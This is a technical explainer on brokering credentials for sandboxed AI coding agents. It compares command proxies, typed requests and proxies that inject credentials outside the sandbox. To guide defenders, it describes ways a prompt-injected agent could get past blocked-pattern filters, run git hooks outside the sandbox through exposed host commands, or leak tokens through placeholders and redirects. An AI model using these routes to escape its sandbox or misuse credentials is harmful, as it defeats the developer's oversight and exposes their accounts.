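If the agent and an editor extension both run under the developer's account, `SO_PEERCRED` returns the same user ID for both, so the broker cannot distinguish them by user ID. The best remedy is to give the agent its own account, run the broker under another, and put the socket in a directory that only the agent's account can enter. On systems with SELinux, which attaches security labels to processes, the kernel can also report the caller's label, which can differ between programs under the same account.

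A process can change the file that the kernel lists as its program, according to *Re: SO_PEERCRED and pidfd*, a 2020 reply from a kernel developer on the Linux kernel mailing list. Checking that file to accept only callers running the genuine `gh` stand-in could therefore give the wrong answer. Even a correct answer would help little against prompt injection, because a misled agent would run the genuine stand-in.

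A process that starts another program also passes on its open connections, unless it has marked their descriptors to close when the new program starts. `SO_PEERCRED` continues to report the process that originally connected, even if a build script from an untrusted dependency now holds the connection. Clients should therefore mark the descriptor to close when they start another program, and the broker should close each connection after one request, as tsafe does. If a connection has to stay open, the broker can turn on `SO_PASSCRED`, which attaches the sender's identity to every message. These measures don't stop malicious code in the sandbox from opening its own connection, so the grant has to be safe for everything in the sandbox to use.

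Process IDs cause a subtler problem because the kernel reuses them. If a client connects as process 4120 and exits, the kernel may give that number to a new process before the broker looks it up, and the broker then examines the wrong program. This can easily matter for command-line clients because they often exit within moments. LWN, a Linux news site, describes how the same kind of error has caused vulnerabilities in programs that examine crashed processes.

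The remedy is a pidfd, a descriptor that refers to one particular process and never to a later one with the same process ID. Mikhalitsyn (2023), in *[PATCH net-next v7 0/4] Add SCM_PIDFD and SO_PEERPIDFD*, proposed a socket option that gives the receiving program a pidfd for its peer. Clients could already send their own pidfds, but this required changing every client and having the receiver verify each pidfd. The option arrived in Linux 6.5, and Boccassi added support for it to D-Bus, which many Linux desktop programs use to communicate. At first the option returned an error if the peer had already exited, but a change by Brauner (2025) lets the kernel return a pidfd in that case too. However, the pidfd identifies the process that connected, which may no longer be the one using the connection.

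If the broker stops without deleting its socket file when a task ends, clients get an error when they connect, and a new broker cannot bind to the same path until someone removes the file. It is more serious if the broker keeps running after the task and accepts requests under a grant nobody needs any more. Deleting the file then prevents new connections but leaves existing ones open, so the broker must also close those and end the session in its records.

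Timeouts help if they end the agent's permission. tsafe has an idle limit that each successful request extends and an absolute limit that nothing extends. Apache Magpie's gateway exits after four idle hours, but a hook restarts it before the next container command, so the timeout saves memory without ending anyone's permission. The broker needs to give the grant itself an expiry time that a restart does not renew.

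Finally, a protocol can gain new options over time. A deployment broker may begin with one operation on staging. Then someone adds a field for the service name so that a second team can use it, and later a field for extra command-line options after a deployment fails. Each change is reasonable, but together they can restore most of the access that the broker was meant to remove. Hardy's compiler went wrong in much the same way, when a new licence changed what its existing code could do.

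A broker can make this growth visible. It should refuse unknown operations and fields, as Apache Magpie's gateway does with parts of Docker's interface it does not recognise. Each new operation should have its own name and require its own grant, so existing tasks do not gain it automatically. Tests should include requests that must fail, such as a deployment to production. The second team can have its own socket with its own fixed service. This takes slightly more work than adding a field, but it leaves the first team's agent with the same access as before.

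## Running the tool outside the agent's sandbox

When a request arrives through the socket, a command proxy runs the real tool outside the sandbox and returns its output. The agent can keep using ordinary `gh` commands, and the tool needs no changes. However, the agent now supplies the arguments to a program that runs on the host with the developer's credential.

### How claw-wrap runs a command

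*claw-wrap* is a small open-source command proxy for agents that run inside Firejail, a sandboxing program for Linux. The same executable file serves as the client inside the sandbox and the daemon outside it. When the agent runs `gh` to open the pull request, this happens:

1. In the sandbox, `gh` is a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, and it leads to claw-wrap. A program can see the name that started it, so the client can tell which tool the agent wants.
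2. The client reads a secret from the file `/run/openclaw/auth`, uses it to sign the request and the current time, and sends both through a Unix socket.
3. The daemon checks the signature, rejects any request more than five seconds old, and checks that the caller has the permitted user ID.
4. It compares the arguments with the blocked patterns for that tool, which are regular expressions, a notation for describing text.
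5. It fetches the credential, usually from `pass`, a password store that keeps its entries in encrypted files.
6. It starts the real `gh` with the credential in an environment variable.
7. While `gh` runs, the daemon streams its output and error messages to the client, which prints them in the sandbox. The client also forwards anything the agent sends to the tool's standard input.

Firejail hides the daemon's configuration file, so the agent cannot read or change the patterns.

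The daemon hands credentials to the tool, which is a separate process, so the project README's claim that they never leave the daemon process isn't quite right. On Linux, a program can usually read the environment of another process under the same account, so an editor extension could read the token while `gh` is running unless the daemon and its tools run under their own account.

On 5 February 2026 the project had four commits and no releases. It illustrates the design well but was too new to have much of a track record.

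### What the signature proves

claw-wrap's signature is an HMAC, a short code calculated from a message and a secret key. The daemon has the same key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the results. A match shows that the sender had the key and that nobody has altered the request since.

But the client has to read the key inside the sandbox, so a malicious dependency can read it too and sign any request. A misled agent uses the genuine client, so its requests are also signed. The signature can only keep out a program that can reach the socket but cannot read the key file.

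The five-second limit defends against replay, which means sending a copy of an earlier valid request. A request copied from an old log will fail. The limit does not stop code that can read the key, since that code can sign a new request. The README does not mention any record of requests the daemon has already accepted, so a copy might still work within the five seconds. A broker can prevent this by requiring a random number in each request and refusing any number already used.

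Moving the key to a relay outside the sandbox would hide it from the agent, but the relay would have to sign whatever the sandbox sent. The signature would tell the daemon only which sandbox sent the request, and a separate socket for each task does that without a key. Any limit on what the agent can do has to come from checking the command itself.

### Host commands and Clawgate

*Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs* describes a similar feature in a sandbox that Cardwell wrote for Claude. The sandbox runs the agent in a Podman container and shares the current directory with it. The developer's configuration pairs a name inside the sandbox with a command on the host. If it pairs `foo` with `bar`, the agent can run `foo`, which contacts the host through a Unix socket. The host runs `bar` with the agent's arguments and input, then returns the output. The agent can't read `bar`, so `bar` could be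 a script that contains a credential.

This works well for narrow commands, such as a host script that takes no arguments and always deploys the latest approved build to staging. Exposing a whole tool is much riskier. Cardwell warns that if the developer exposes `git`, the agent could create a repository with a hook (a script that `git` runs automatically at certain points, such as a commit) and then ask the host to run `git` there, which would run the hook outside the sandbox.

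Cardwell mounts the project's `.git` folder read-only because he prefers to make the commits himself. The agent can search the history but cannot change the hooks. The mount doesn't cover a second repository that the agent creates elsewhere in the shared directory, so exposing `git` as a host command would probably still be unsafe.

*Clawgate* uses HTTP instead of a Unix socket. A script in the sandbox sends a command name and a list of arguments to a server on the host. If the name is on a list of allowed commands, the server runs the command with credentials in its environment and returns the output. By default, the list contains only `gog`, which the project's examples use to search Gmail.

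Clawgate doesn't restrict command arguments. Its README lists its protection against abuse of allowed commands as "Partial" and mentions rate limiting for version 1. Rate limiting would slow down a misled agent, but a single request may be enough to cause harm.

Clawgate's default settings are also too open. The server listens on every network interface and requires a token only if the developer sets one. Without a token or a firewall, any computer that can reach the port can run the allowed commands with the developer's credentials. Users should set the token and make the server listen only on an address that the container needs. Clawgate was at version 0.1.0 in April 2026.

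### Why filtering command text is weak

Blocked patterns are easy to add to a command proxy, but they may not make it much safer. Anthropic's Claude Code uses patterns to decide which commands need the user's approval. Its documentation calls patterns that restrict a command's arguments "fragile" and warns that a rule against a program is not a security boundary around it. UT Austin's lecture slides on agent permissions describe such rules as guardrails against accidents.

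Besides matching text, Claude Code splits compound commands into their parts, looks past some programs that only start other programs, and asks the user about any command longer than 10,000 characters because its analysis stops at that length. Anthropic still recommends the sandbox for limits that must not depend on how a command is worded.

A command proxy has an easier job in one respect. The shell in the sandbox interprets variables, separators and redirections before the client starts, so the daemon can receive a plain list of arguments. If it passes this list to the tool without using another shell, it avoids those problems. The others come from the tools:

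- Tools accept equivalent spellings. An option may have a long and a short form, and it may work in several positions. Some tools also have a general subcommand that can send almost any request to the service, so the same deletion can look completely different.
- Tools read configuration. A file or environment variable can define a new name for a command or change its defaults, and neither appears in the arguments.
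- Tools load extensions. Both `gh` and `kubectl` can run add-ons under new subcommand names, which no existing pattern covers.
- Tools start other programs, such as a text editor, a pager that displays long output, or a git hook. Claude Code asks for approval when a command changes directory and then runs git, because the new directory's hooks may run.
- Tools write files. An option that saves output to a chosen path may overwrite a script or configuration file that another program uses later.

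A pattern can also block harmless commands. claw-wrap's example rule rejects the word "delete" followed by a force option. The pattern has a space between the two, so the daemon presumably joins the arguments into one line before checking them. If so, it would also reject a command to create a pull request whose title mentions the forbidden command.

A list of forbidden patterns allows any command it doesn't match, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. When a new version of `gh` adds a subcommand, the agent can use it until someone notices and writes a pattern for it.

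A missed pattern is worse in a command proxy than in an ordinary permission system, where the sandbox still confines whatever runs. A command proxy runs the tool outside the sandbox with the real credential, and any code the agent can make the tool run also runs there. A missed option can therefore let the agent escape the sandbox. The daemon can reduce the damage by running the tool in a second sandbox, without the developer's home directory and with network access only to the service. Code run through the tool could still misuse the credential, but it could not reach the rest of the computer.

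### Replacing blocked patterns with a typed request

Suppose the developer in the running example lets the agent use `gh` through a command proxy, and writes patterns to block deleting a repository and adding a collaborator. The agent keeps every other power that `gh` has, in all forty repositories. Yet to open the pull request it only needs to supply this:

```json
{
  "operation": "open_pull_request",
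  "repository": "example/shop",
  "branch": "agent/fix-417",
  "title": "Correct rounding in basket total"
}
```

This is a typed request, in which each field has a fixed meaning and a fixed range of values. The broker never treats it as a command. Instead, it does the following:

1. It looks for `open_pull_request` in the grant, and refuses the request if the operation or any field is unfamiliar.
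2. It checks that the repository is exactly the one in the grant.
3. It checks that the branch begins with `agent/`, followed only by lowercase letters, digits and hyphens.
4. It checks that the title is a single line of at most 120 characters.
5. It builds the list of arguments itself, taking the target branch and the description from the grant.

The result has one argument on each line:

```
/usr/bin/gh
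pr
create
--repo=example/shop
--base=main
--head=agent/fix-417
--title=Correct rounding in basket total
--body=Fix for issue 417, opened by a coding agent.
```

The equals signs attach each value to its option, so the tool cannot read a title that begins with a hyphen as another option. The broker passes the list to the operating system without a shell, so a semicolon in the title does not start a new command. The developer no longer needs a rule against deleting repositories, because the agent has no way to request a deletion.

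*cmd2host* works similarly. The agent calls it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools. For each operation, the developer writes an argument template with typed parameters, and cmd2host refuses any operation that the project's configuration does not allow. The session token is tied to one repository, so the agent can't choose another project's configuration. If anyone edits the configuration, cmd2host refuses every operation until someone approves the new version.

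A parameter's type alone restricts its value very little. The sample parameter in cmd2host's README is a "string", which can be almost any text, so most of the protection comes from further limits, such as which branch names are allowed. An operation can also permit extra flags, and the developer has to examine each one as carefully as a new operation.

| Project | How it checks the caller | What it checks in the command | State |
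|---|---|---|---|
| *claw-wrap* | Signature, time and user ID | Tool name and blocked patterns | Four commits and no releases, February 2026 |
| Cardwell's host commands | Describes no check beyond the sandbox's own socket | Command name | Personal project |
| *Clawgate* | Optional token | Command name | Version 0.1.0, April 2026 |
| *cmd2host* | Session token that expires after 24 hours | Operation, typed values, branches and paths | 135 commits, April 2026 |

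The branch must reach GitHub before anyone can open a pull request from it, and this step is harder to make safe. If the broker runs `git push` in the agent's working directory, git reads configuration and hooks that the agent may have changed.

GitHub avoids the problem in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in automated jobs. As GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains, the agent only records the actions it wants in a structured form, and a separate job with its own permissions carries out those the workflow allows. According to *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the second job receives the agent's commits as a patch, a text file that lists the changes. It checks out its own copy of the repository, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request. The agent's git settings and the hooks in its `.git` folder are not carried over. A broker on a laptop could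 do the same with a clean copy of the repository that the agent cannot write to.

GitHub also limits what the pull request contains. By default, a run can open one pull request, with at most 100 changed files and a patch of up to 1,024 KB. The job refuses changes to dependency lists, agent instruction files, and the `.github` directory, which holds the repository's automated jobs. Without limits like these, a valid request could include a change to the project's build system. The developer can also require every pull request to be a draft, and the agent can't override that setting.

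### The cost in flexibility

With typed requests, the agent can do only what someone has already written an operation for. If a test fails for an unrelated reason and there is no operation for rerunning it, the agent has to stop until the developer adds one. Typed requests can also break existing scripts. The `gh` program that cmd2host installs in the container only prints instructions for using the MCP tools, so scripts that call `gh` no longer work.

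GitHub's approach also delays results. GitHub acknowledges that it adds one extra job. A larger inconvenience, described in SSW's *chain agentic workflows together*, is that the writes happen only after the agent's workflow has finished. An agent cannot open a pull request and then use its number in a later step of the same workflow, so the developer has to split the work into separate workflows. A local broker that carries out each request while the agent waits does not have this problem.

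Requiring typed requests only for writes and letting the agent run any read-only command is convenient, but it exposes every private repository the developer can read. The commands run with the developer's credential, and their output goes straight to the agent. cmd2host's read-only template avoids this by listing each allowed read operation, such as viewing a pull request. Blocked patterns are still useful for catching honest mistakes, as long as nothing important depends on them.

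### Secrets in the output

A command proxy returns the tool's output to the sandbox, and the output may include the credential. Many command-line tools have a command that prints their token or key so that scripts can use it. If the proxy allows this command, the agent receives the credential. claw-wrap's promise that credentials never enter the sandbox therefore depends partly on its blocked patterns.

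Tools can also reveal a credential by accident. A debugging option may print the headers of each web request, including the one containing the token, and an error message may include an address with a password in it. Some commands print environment variables, where claw-wrap and Clawgate put the credential. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of leak in agent skills.

The broker can search the output for secrets it knows and remove them. *clawbox_proxy*, a library for relaying web requests, includes a leak detector that the developer supplies with known secrets. Cardwell's web proxy removes the real token if a service sends it back, which he describes as basic protection. A command proxy could apply the same check to a tool's output, but several things make it unreliable:

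- The tool may print the secret in an encoded form, which an exact search misses.
- In streamed output, half of the secret may arrive in one piece and half in the next. For a 40-character token, the broker has to hold back the last 39 characters of each piece until more output arrives or the tool finishes.
- The command may create a new secret or fetch one from the service, and the broker has no copy of it to search for.

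Typed requests allow a stronger remedy, because each type has a predictable successful result. After opening a pull request, the broker can check that `gh` returned a URL in the right repository and pass on only that URL. If the command fails, the broker can return a short error from a fixed list and keep the full message in a log outside the sandbox. The agent will find short errors harder to diagnose, so the list needs to be specific enough to distinguish "the branch does not exist" from "GitHub refused the credential".

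### Files, working directories and environment variables

A file path can mean different things inside and outside the sandbox. Suppose the agent writes a description of its fix in `notes.md` and gives `gh` that path. The real `gh` runs on the host, where the path may not exist or may point to a different file. If it points to one of the developer's private files, `gh` may publish that file in the pull request. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, because the tool can open a file that the agent cannot.

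Checking that the path begins with an approved directory is not enough. According to UT Austin's slides, a path string is not a filesystem boundary, and programs should resolve symbolic links and parent-directory references before checking the location. Even then, the agent may be able to replace the file or a link after the check but before the tool opens the file.

Sending a file's contents is safer than sending its path. The client opens `notes.md` inside the sandbox, where the agent's own permissions apply, and sends the text to the broker, which can set a size limit. claw-wrap and Cardwell's host commands both forward standard input, so they can pass the text to a tool that reads it from there. Clawgate's documented request has fields only for the command and its arguments, not for standard input. For output files, the broker should have the tool write to a new temporary directory and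 then send the contents back, so that the agent never chooses a path on the host.

The broker should also set the tool's environment variables, because they can determine which configuration the tool reads, which editor it starts or which server it contacts. claw-wrap lets the developer set certain variables that the agent cannot override. It is better to start with an empty environment and add only the variables the tool needs, since the developer then doesn't have to predict which ones are dangerous.

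cmd2host records the full path of each program when it creates a project's configuration. Its developers did this because the daemon sometimes couldn't find tools installed with Homebrew, a package manager for the Mac. It also prevents a changed search path from substituting another program with the same name.

Many tools look for settings in the working directory, and `gh` can use it to work out which repository to act on. If the broker ran `gh` in the agent's project folder, the agent could influence which repository `gh` acts on by editing the project's repository configuration. For the pull request, the broker can run `gh` in an empty directory that the agent cannot write to, since the argument list already names the repository and the branch.

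## Adding the credential after a request leaves the sandbox

A command proxy runs the tool on the host, so a mistake in its checks can let the agent run code outside the sandbox. With credential injection, the real `gh` runs inside the sandbox and holds only a harmless placeholder for the token. A proxy outside the sandbox supplies the real token when `gh` contacts GitHub. Existing scripts keep working, and any file access or git hook has only the sandbox's permissions. However, the broker has to decide which network requests to allow, and these can be harder to interpret than commands.

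### The route of one request

Infisical, a company that makes software for storing secrets, also develops Agent Vault, an open-source product that is a broker despite its name. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* includes a walkthrough of one GitHub request. For the pull request in the running example, the steps are:

1. Before the agent starts, the developer gives the real token to the broker and sets `GH_TOKEN` in the sandbox to a placeholder such as `__github_token__`. `gh` won't contact GitHub without a token, and the placeholder satisfies that check.
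2. The agent runs `gh`, which prepares a request to `api.github.com`. It puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header, the line of a web request that carries credentials.
3. An environment variable, `HTTPS_PROXY`, directs `gh` to the proxy, and the sandbox blocks every other route out.
4. The proxy ends the encrypted connection. Normally `gh` would encrypt the request all the way to GitHub and check a certificate to confirm that it had reached the right place. Here the proxy presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`, signed by a certificate authority (CA) that programs in the sandbox trust. The proxy can then read and change the request.
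5. The proxy identifies the agent and looks for a rule that matches the destination.
6. It replaces the placeholder with the real token.
7. It opens a new encrypted connection to GitHub, checks GitHub's genuine certificate and sends the request.
8. GitHub's response travels back through the proxy to `gh`.

Step 3 must be compulsory. Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy*, the documentation for an older product that runs on the developer's own computer, describes how to enforce it. On macOS, the sandbox permits outgoing connections only to the proxy's port. On Linux, the sandbox has no network interface, and the agent reaches the proxy through a Unix socket. The proxy looks up domain names for programs in the sandbox, which cannot do so themselves. A tool that ignores the proxy setting therefore fails with the error "Could not resolve host", and malicious code cannot hide data in name lookups. If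 a Linux machine cannot provide this isolation, Infisical's tool prints a warning and shares the host's network, which allows programs to bypass the proxy.

Step 4 creates a new secret, the CA's private key. Anyone who holds it can impersonate any website to programs that trust the CA. Many tools use environment variables to determine which CAs to trust, so trust in this CA can be limited to the sandbox. On a Mac, `gh` and most other tools written in Go use the system's list of trusted CAs instead, so Infisical adds the CA to the developer's login keychain after a password prompt. The developer's browser may then trust it too, which makes theft of the key more serious. Infisical hides the key from the sandbox, but other programs running under the developer's account can probably read it. On Linux, Infisical creates a new CA for each run and keeps its key in memory.

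### Setting a header or replacing a placeholder

A proxy can set the credential header regardless of what the agent sent, or it can search the request for the placeholder and replace it with the real credential. Infisical's *Proxied services* describes both methods for the older product that Agent Vault replaces.

If the proxy sets the header, the agent doesn't need a placeholder, but someone has to configure the proxy to send each credential in the form its service requires. This approach also brings back ambient authority, because the proxy adds the credential to every matching request, including one from a malicious dependency that never had a placeholder.

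Replacing a placeholder works wherever in the request a service requires the credential. The messaging service Telegram, for example, requires it in the path of the web address. However, this lets the agent decide where the real credential goes. Suppose the agent posts a comment on the pull request describing its setup and includes the value of `GH_TOKEN`, which is the placeholder. If the proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies, it sends the real token to GitHub, an approved host, as part of the comment, and everyone who can read the repository can see it.

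The remedy is to replace placeholders only in headers unless a service needs something else. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* calls the body the broader exposure, because agents often assemble it from the content they are working on. By default, though, Anthropic replaces placeholders in both headers and bodies. *Manage credentials* says Docker's experimental custom secrets replace a placeholder anywhere in the request. NVIDIA's *Providers* says OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents, has a safer default and replaces placeholders in bodies only if the developer turns that on.

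### Docker, Infisical, NVIDIA and Anthropic compared

| Product | Where the proxy runs | What limits the destination | Where the credential can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | On the developer's computer, outside the sandbox | A list of domains for each service | The service's credential header; for custom secrets, anywhere in the request |
| Infisical Agent Vault | On a separate machine | Rules that match a credential to a service | Wherever the placeholder appears |
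| NVIDIA OpenShell | Outside the sandbox's agent process | Host, port and path, plus a separate network policy | Headers, query parameters and the path; bodies and some other places if the developer turns them on |
| Anthropic Managed Agents, a hosted service | At the edge of the sandbox's network | A list of allowed hosts | Headers, bodies or both |

The method has spread quickly among companies that host agents. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes it for agents on Google's Gemini API, and OpenAI uses it in its hosted sandboxes.

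Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* explains that the developer can have Docker obtain the token by running `gh auth token` on the host. Docker keeps the token for 55 minutes by default, then runs the command again. The agent can open the pull request with `gh pr create` as usual, with all the access of the developer's ordinary token. Every new sandbox can also use the token unless the developer limits it to one sandbox.

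OpenShell checks that its network policy allows the program to contact the destination, and separately that the credential's own rule covers the host, port and path. If only the first check passes, the proxy refuses the request and records a security finding. It also refuses expired or unrecognised placeholders.

Other products let a mismatched request continue. Anthropic sends it with the placeholder still in it, and Infisical's older proxy forwards it unchanged unless the developer blocks unmatched hosts. The real credential stays secret either way, but the service only reports a failed login, so the developer may not realise that an agent tried to send the credential somewhere unexpected.

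Infisical recommends running Agent Vault on a separate machine from the agent because two containers on one host share a kernel, and a single kernel flaw could expose the credentials. Distance between the machines adds a delay to each request, and an agent may make hundreds in a row, so Infisical advises keeping them close together. It gives no measurements of the delay.

### How Anthropic handles Git

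Managed Agents uses placeholders for credentials with most command-line tools, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists the Notion and Sentry tools as examples. For Git, the developer instead supplies a repository's address and a token when creating the session.

Anthropic's *Managed Agents* says that the token never enters the container. Git's requests go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox. This is clearer than the account in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which says that Anthropic uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then wires the token into the "local git remote", the setting that tells git where to push and pull. Taken literally, that would leave the token in a file that any code in the sandbox could read.

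The agent opens the pull request through GitHub's MCP server, according to Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*. When the agent calls a tool on that server, a different proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the GitHub credential from a vault and makes the call. The running example therefore needs a GitHub credential in two places, for pushing the branch and for opening the pull request, and the developer has to limit both. Anthropic says that creating pull requests requires the broad `repo` scope.

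Anthropic argues that narrowing a token's permissions is not enough, because doing so relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with limited access, and that assumption weakens as the model improves. This is a good reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox. But keeping a token out of the sandbox does not limit what the agent's requests can do with it, so narrow permissions matter just as much when the token is added outside.

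### A test of a commercial broker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether injection hides credentials in practice. They work for Corvic AI and tested its product, Corvic Security Vault, so the evaluation isn't independent. The product uses a record called a connector to pair a credential with one service's address. The agent's code names the connector, and the broker adds the credential as a header to requests for that address.

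The researchers ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox on 27 September 2026. One used a connector for FRED, a service that provides economic data, and the other used a connector for GitHub. Together they made 16 checks, or probes, and the researchers set the expected result of each one in advance. The probes covered seven areas:

- five tested whether the broker adds the credential only for the connector's own host
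- two looked for credentials in environment variables
- two looked for them in files
- two tested whether unrelated websites received them
- two tested whether the agent's code could see them
- two tried to reach the metadata services that supply credentials on rented machines
- one tested whether an authorised connector worked

All 16 probes gave the expected security result. GitHub returned the account's identity even though the agent's code had sent no `Authorization` header. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables appeared to hold a secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Three test websites that echo requests showed no token. OpenAI's API, which neither connector covered, replied that the request had no credentials. Requests to the AWS and Google metadata services timed out after six seconds.

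The successful GitHub login makes the other GitHub results more convincing because it shows that the broker was using the token while the researchers searched for it. Without that login, the results could also have come from a sandbox that had no credentials to leak.

The FRED experiment had no such confirmation because its connector failed. FRED requires the key in a query parameter, a named value at the end of a web address, but the connector was set to send it in a header, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored functionality separately from security, so they fairly call this a functional failure with a secure outcome, and it does not reduce the 16 out of 16. But without a successful login, they could not confirm that the broker was adding a valid FRED key to any request, so the key's absence from the test websites is weaker evidence of security.

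The researchers also rated eight threats before and after adding the broker. Each score is the threat's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| A credential goes to the wrong website | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
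| A connector has more permission than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| A credential leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Someone misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the order makes sense. The score for a connector with too much permission falls only from 20 to 15, since hiding a token that can write to a repository does not stop the agent from writing with it. Kenney and colleagues say that this threat and prompt injection "move least", but in their table prompt injection falls by more than half and misconfiguration falls by the fewest points. Excessive permission and prompt injection do have the highest remaining scores.

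No experiment supports the decrease for prompt injection, because none of the probes gave a model hostile text to read. The researchers say running an established prompt-injection benchmark would be the most valuable next step.

The tests did not cover chains of redirects, DNS rebinding (making a domain name point to a different machine), token refreshes, MCP sessions, browser tools or an attack by the connector's own service. The probes were not repeated to see whether results varied, and the searches for known token patterns could have missed unfamiliar formats. The tests also did not verify how the product encrypts stored tokens, separates its customers or keeps its logs. The results are therefore good evidence that the broker hid a working GitHub token from ordinary searches, but weaker evidence that it would hide one from a determined attacker.

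### Which command-line tools work

FRED's missing key is one example of a wider compatibility problem. Injection works best when a tool sends its credential unchanged over HTTP and accepts the proxy's certificate.

| What the tool does | Does injection work? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a token in a header | Yes, in all four products | Limit replacement to headers |
| Sends a token in a query parameter | OpenShell and Agent Vault support it; Managed Agents offers only headers and bodies | Use a proxy that supports it, and keep full addresses out of logs |
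| Signs AWS requests | Only if the proxy can sign them again | Turn on signing in the proxy, or issue temporary credentials |
| Connects over SSH | No | Use git over HTTPS |
| Uses a database's own protocol | No | Issue a temporary database login, or run a fixed query outside the sandbox |
| Accepts only certain certificates (certificate pinning) | No, because it rejects the proxy's certificate | Add the proxy's CA if the tool permits it, or use a command proxy |
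| Ignores proxy settings | No; in a strict sandbox it cannot connect | Redirect its traffic at the network level, or choose another tool |

Basic authentication, a common header format that Git often uses over HTTPS, encodes the username and token together, so a simple text search can't find the placeholder. NVIDIA's proxy decodes the header, replaces the placeholder and encodes the result again.

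The staging deployment is harder than the pull request because `aws` uses its secret key to sign each request and never sends the key itself. If `aws` has a placeholder instead of the key, the signature is invalid, and the request contains no placeholder secret for the proxy to replace. Anthropic warns that Managed Agents has this problem. OpenShell can re-sign the request with the real credentials before forwarding it. NVIDIA says this works with `curl` and boto3, AWS's Python library. `aws` shares much of its code with boto3, so re-signing probably works with `aws` too.

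`kubectl` may reject the proxy's certificate because its configuration file often names a CA for the cluster, and `kubectl` then trusts only that CA. The developer can put the proxy's CA in the sandbox's copy of that file. Some clusters also require a client certificate, which `kubectl` presents while it sets up the encrypted connection. The proxy cannot supply this certificate by replacing text in the request, so it needs the certificate and its private key to make its own connection to the cluster.

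Anthropic rejects SSH addresses for repositories, and Infisical removes the environment variable that points to the developer's SSH agent. Docker instead forwards the SSH agent into the sandbox, where any code can use it to produce signatures, although the network policy still limits SSH connections.

A strict sandbox can also block access to local databases. Programs usually connect to a database on the same computer without going through the proxy, and Infisical's sandbox blocks that connection. The developer could start a test database inside the sandbox instead.

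Some failures have simple fixes. A tool may reject a placeholder that doesn't look like a real key, so Infisical lets the developer choose one in the right format. `gh` may fail to start if the sandbox hides its configuration file. Infisical advises giving `gh` an empty configuration directory, because making the original file readable could expose the GitHub token.

Tools that exchange a stored secret for a session token also create a security problem, because the proxy puts the real secret in the first request and the service replies with a new token that the agent can read. Anthropic replaces text only in outgoing requests, so it advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the new token in the vault. Docker handles this kind of login on the host for some agents, but for third-party agents it does not support, a login inside the sandbox leaves the real token there.

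### Redirects

A service can reply to a request with a redirect, which tells the client to try a different address. If the proxy returns the redirect to the tool, the tool sends a new request and the proxy checks the new destination. But if the proxy follows the redirect itself and keeps the headers, it may send the real token to a host that no rule covers. A proxy should therefore return redirects to the tool, or at least remove the credential and repeat its checks before following one.

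Redirects are more dangerous when the proxy adds the key as a query parameter. Many servers copy the original request's parameters into the redirect address, so the real key reaches the sandbox even if the proxy refuses the next request.

The proxy must also connect to the same host it checked. A request can name its destination in more than one place, so a proxy that checks one name but connects to another could send the credential to the wrong service. joe-b-security's *Improving a Coding Agent Harness* describes a small broker that always connects to the domain stored with the secret. Checking the service's certificate in step 7 also helps protect the credential if a domain name starts pointing to an attacker's machine, since the attacker is unlikely to have a valid certificate for that domain.

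### Services that return the credential

Some services return the headers they received, usually on a page meant for testing or in a detailed error message. If an approved service does this, the real token enters the sandbox in the response. Kenney and colleagues tested such services only as unapproved destinations, so their results confirm that the broker limited where the token went but don't show what would happen if an approved service returned it.

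NVIDIA says OpenShell does not change response content, so it would pass the token on. A proxy can search responses for the real credential, but this has the same gaps as searching a command's output. It is safer not to approve test pages, and to keep credentials out of request bodies, which services often store and display later.

joe-b-security filters the output of commands as well. In one of four trial runs, a sandboxed command printed the broker's own file of secrets. The filter removed the secret before the text entered the session history, and a later search of the session files, traces and logs found no copy. But the command had already read the secret, and malicious code could have encoded it to avoid the filter. The sandbox should have hidden that file, with the filter only as a second defence.

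### Rules that match a host but not an operation

The broadest rule approves every host. Anthropic offers it for developers who cannot list their hosts in advance, but strongly recommends a specific list. Under this rule, a misled agent can send the placeholder to an attacker's website, and the proxy will put the real key in the request.

A list of allowed hosts prevents this theft but permits misuse. `api.github.com` handles both pull requests and collaborators, so a rule that names only the host cannot allow one and block the other. Docker's built-in rules and Anthropic's lists of allowed hosts both name only hosts. joe-b-security lists the lack of limits on paths and methods as a gap in that broker.

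Infisical's older proxy can match the beginning of a path, so a rule can apply to one repository's section of the API. OpenShell can also check the method, which is the type of request. One NVIDIA example permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that normally read data without changing it.

However, paths and methods don't always identify the operation. `gh` creates pull requests through GitHub's GraphQL interface, where every operation is a POST request to the same path, with the details in the body. A rule that uses only the path and method to let `gh` create a pull request therefore also lets it merge one. Permitting only GET requests would stop `gh` from even listing pull requests through GraphQL. Many AWS services also use one path for all their operations and name the operation in a header or the body.

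The proxy has to interpret each service's request format to tell these operations apart, and it has to refuse any request it cannot interpret. For the pull request, the developer could instead use a small client that calls GitHub's older REST interface, where each repository has its own path for creating pull requests. The developer can also give the proxy a token that works only in that repository, so GitHub refuses requests for other repositories even if the proxy's rule is too broad.

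## Issuing narrow, short-lived credentials for one task

The broker uses its stronger credential to request a token that works in only one repository. The service that issues the token enforces its limits, so they still apply if the broker later approves a request it should have refused or if someone steals the token.

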